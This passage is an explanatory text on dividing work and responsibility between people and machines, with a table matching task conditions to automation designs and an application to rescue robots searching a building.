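This reply shows that a machine can be a teammate without being responsible for anything, but Robert's warning is about what people will come to believe. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, 1,534 Microsoft workers disagreed over whether AI should own outcomes, so people may not share an understanding of responsibility. The experiments on diffusion of responsibility also have mixed results. A useful test would give two groups the same machine, call it a tool in one and a teammate in the other, and record who checks its work.

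A job title doesn't determine who is responsible. A rescuer who has to certify every room as empty but can't see the camera pictures is blamed for mistakes they have no way to prevent.

### Matching the design to the task

| Task condition | Design it favors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is better and the person has little to add | The machine does the whole task | Vaccaro and colleagues on performance; Wiczorek and Meyer on weighting advice |
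| The machine can tell which cases it may get wrong | The machine settles the clear cases and a person the rest | Agarwal and colleagues on fact-checking |
| The work needs rapid calculation or follows clear rules | The machine acts within limits people set | No gain from guidance in Cummings and colleagues' tracking and neutralizing tasks |
| One person supervises many machines | The person sets goals and the machines divide the work | Workload studies that Rebensky and colleagues review |
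| Somebody has to answer for an irreversible act | A named person decides, with the information to do so | Legal and moral argument, with little experimental evidence |
| The person has knowledge or a view of the task that the machine lacks | Both plan together | More targets found in Cummings and colleagues' search task |
| The person may have to take over after a breakdown | The person keeps part of the decisions | The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues |

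The building search meets several of these conditions. The robot's software should control its tracks, because corrections must be fast. The rescuer and the robot should choose rooms together while witnesses are still supplying information. A named rescuer should decide whether to send in a crew. If the same rescuer supervises six robots, choosing every room together will take too long, so the rescuer could mark the most likely rooms on the map and leave the robots to divide the others.
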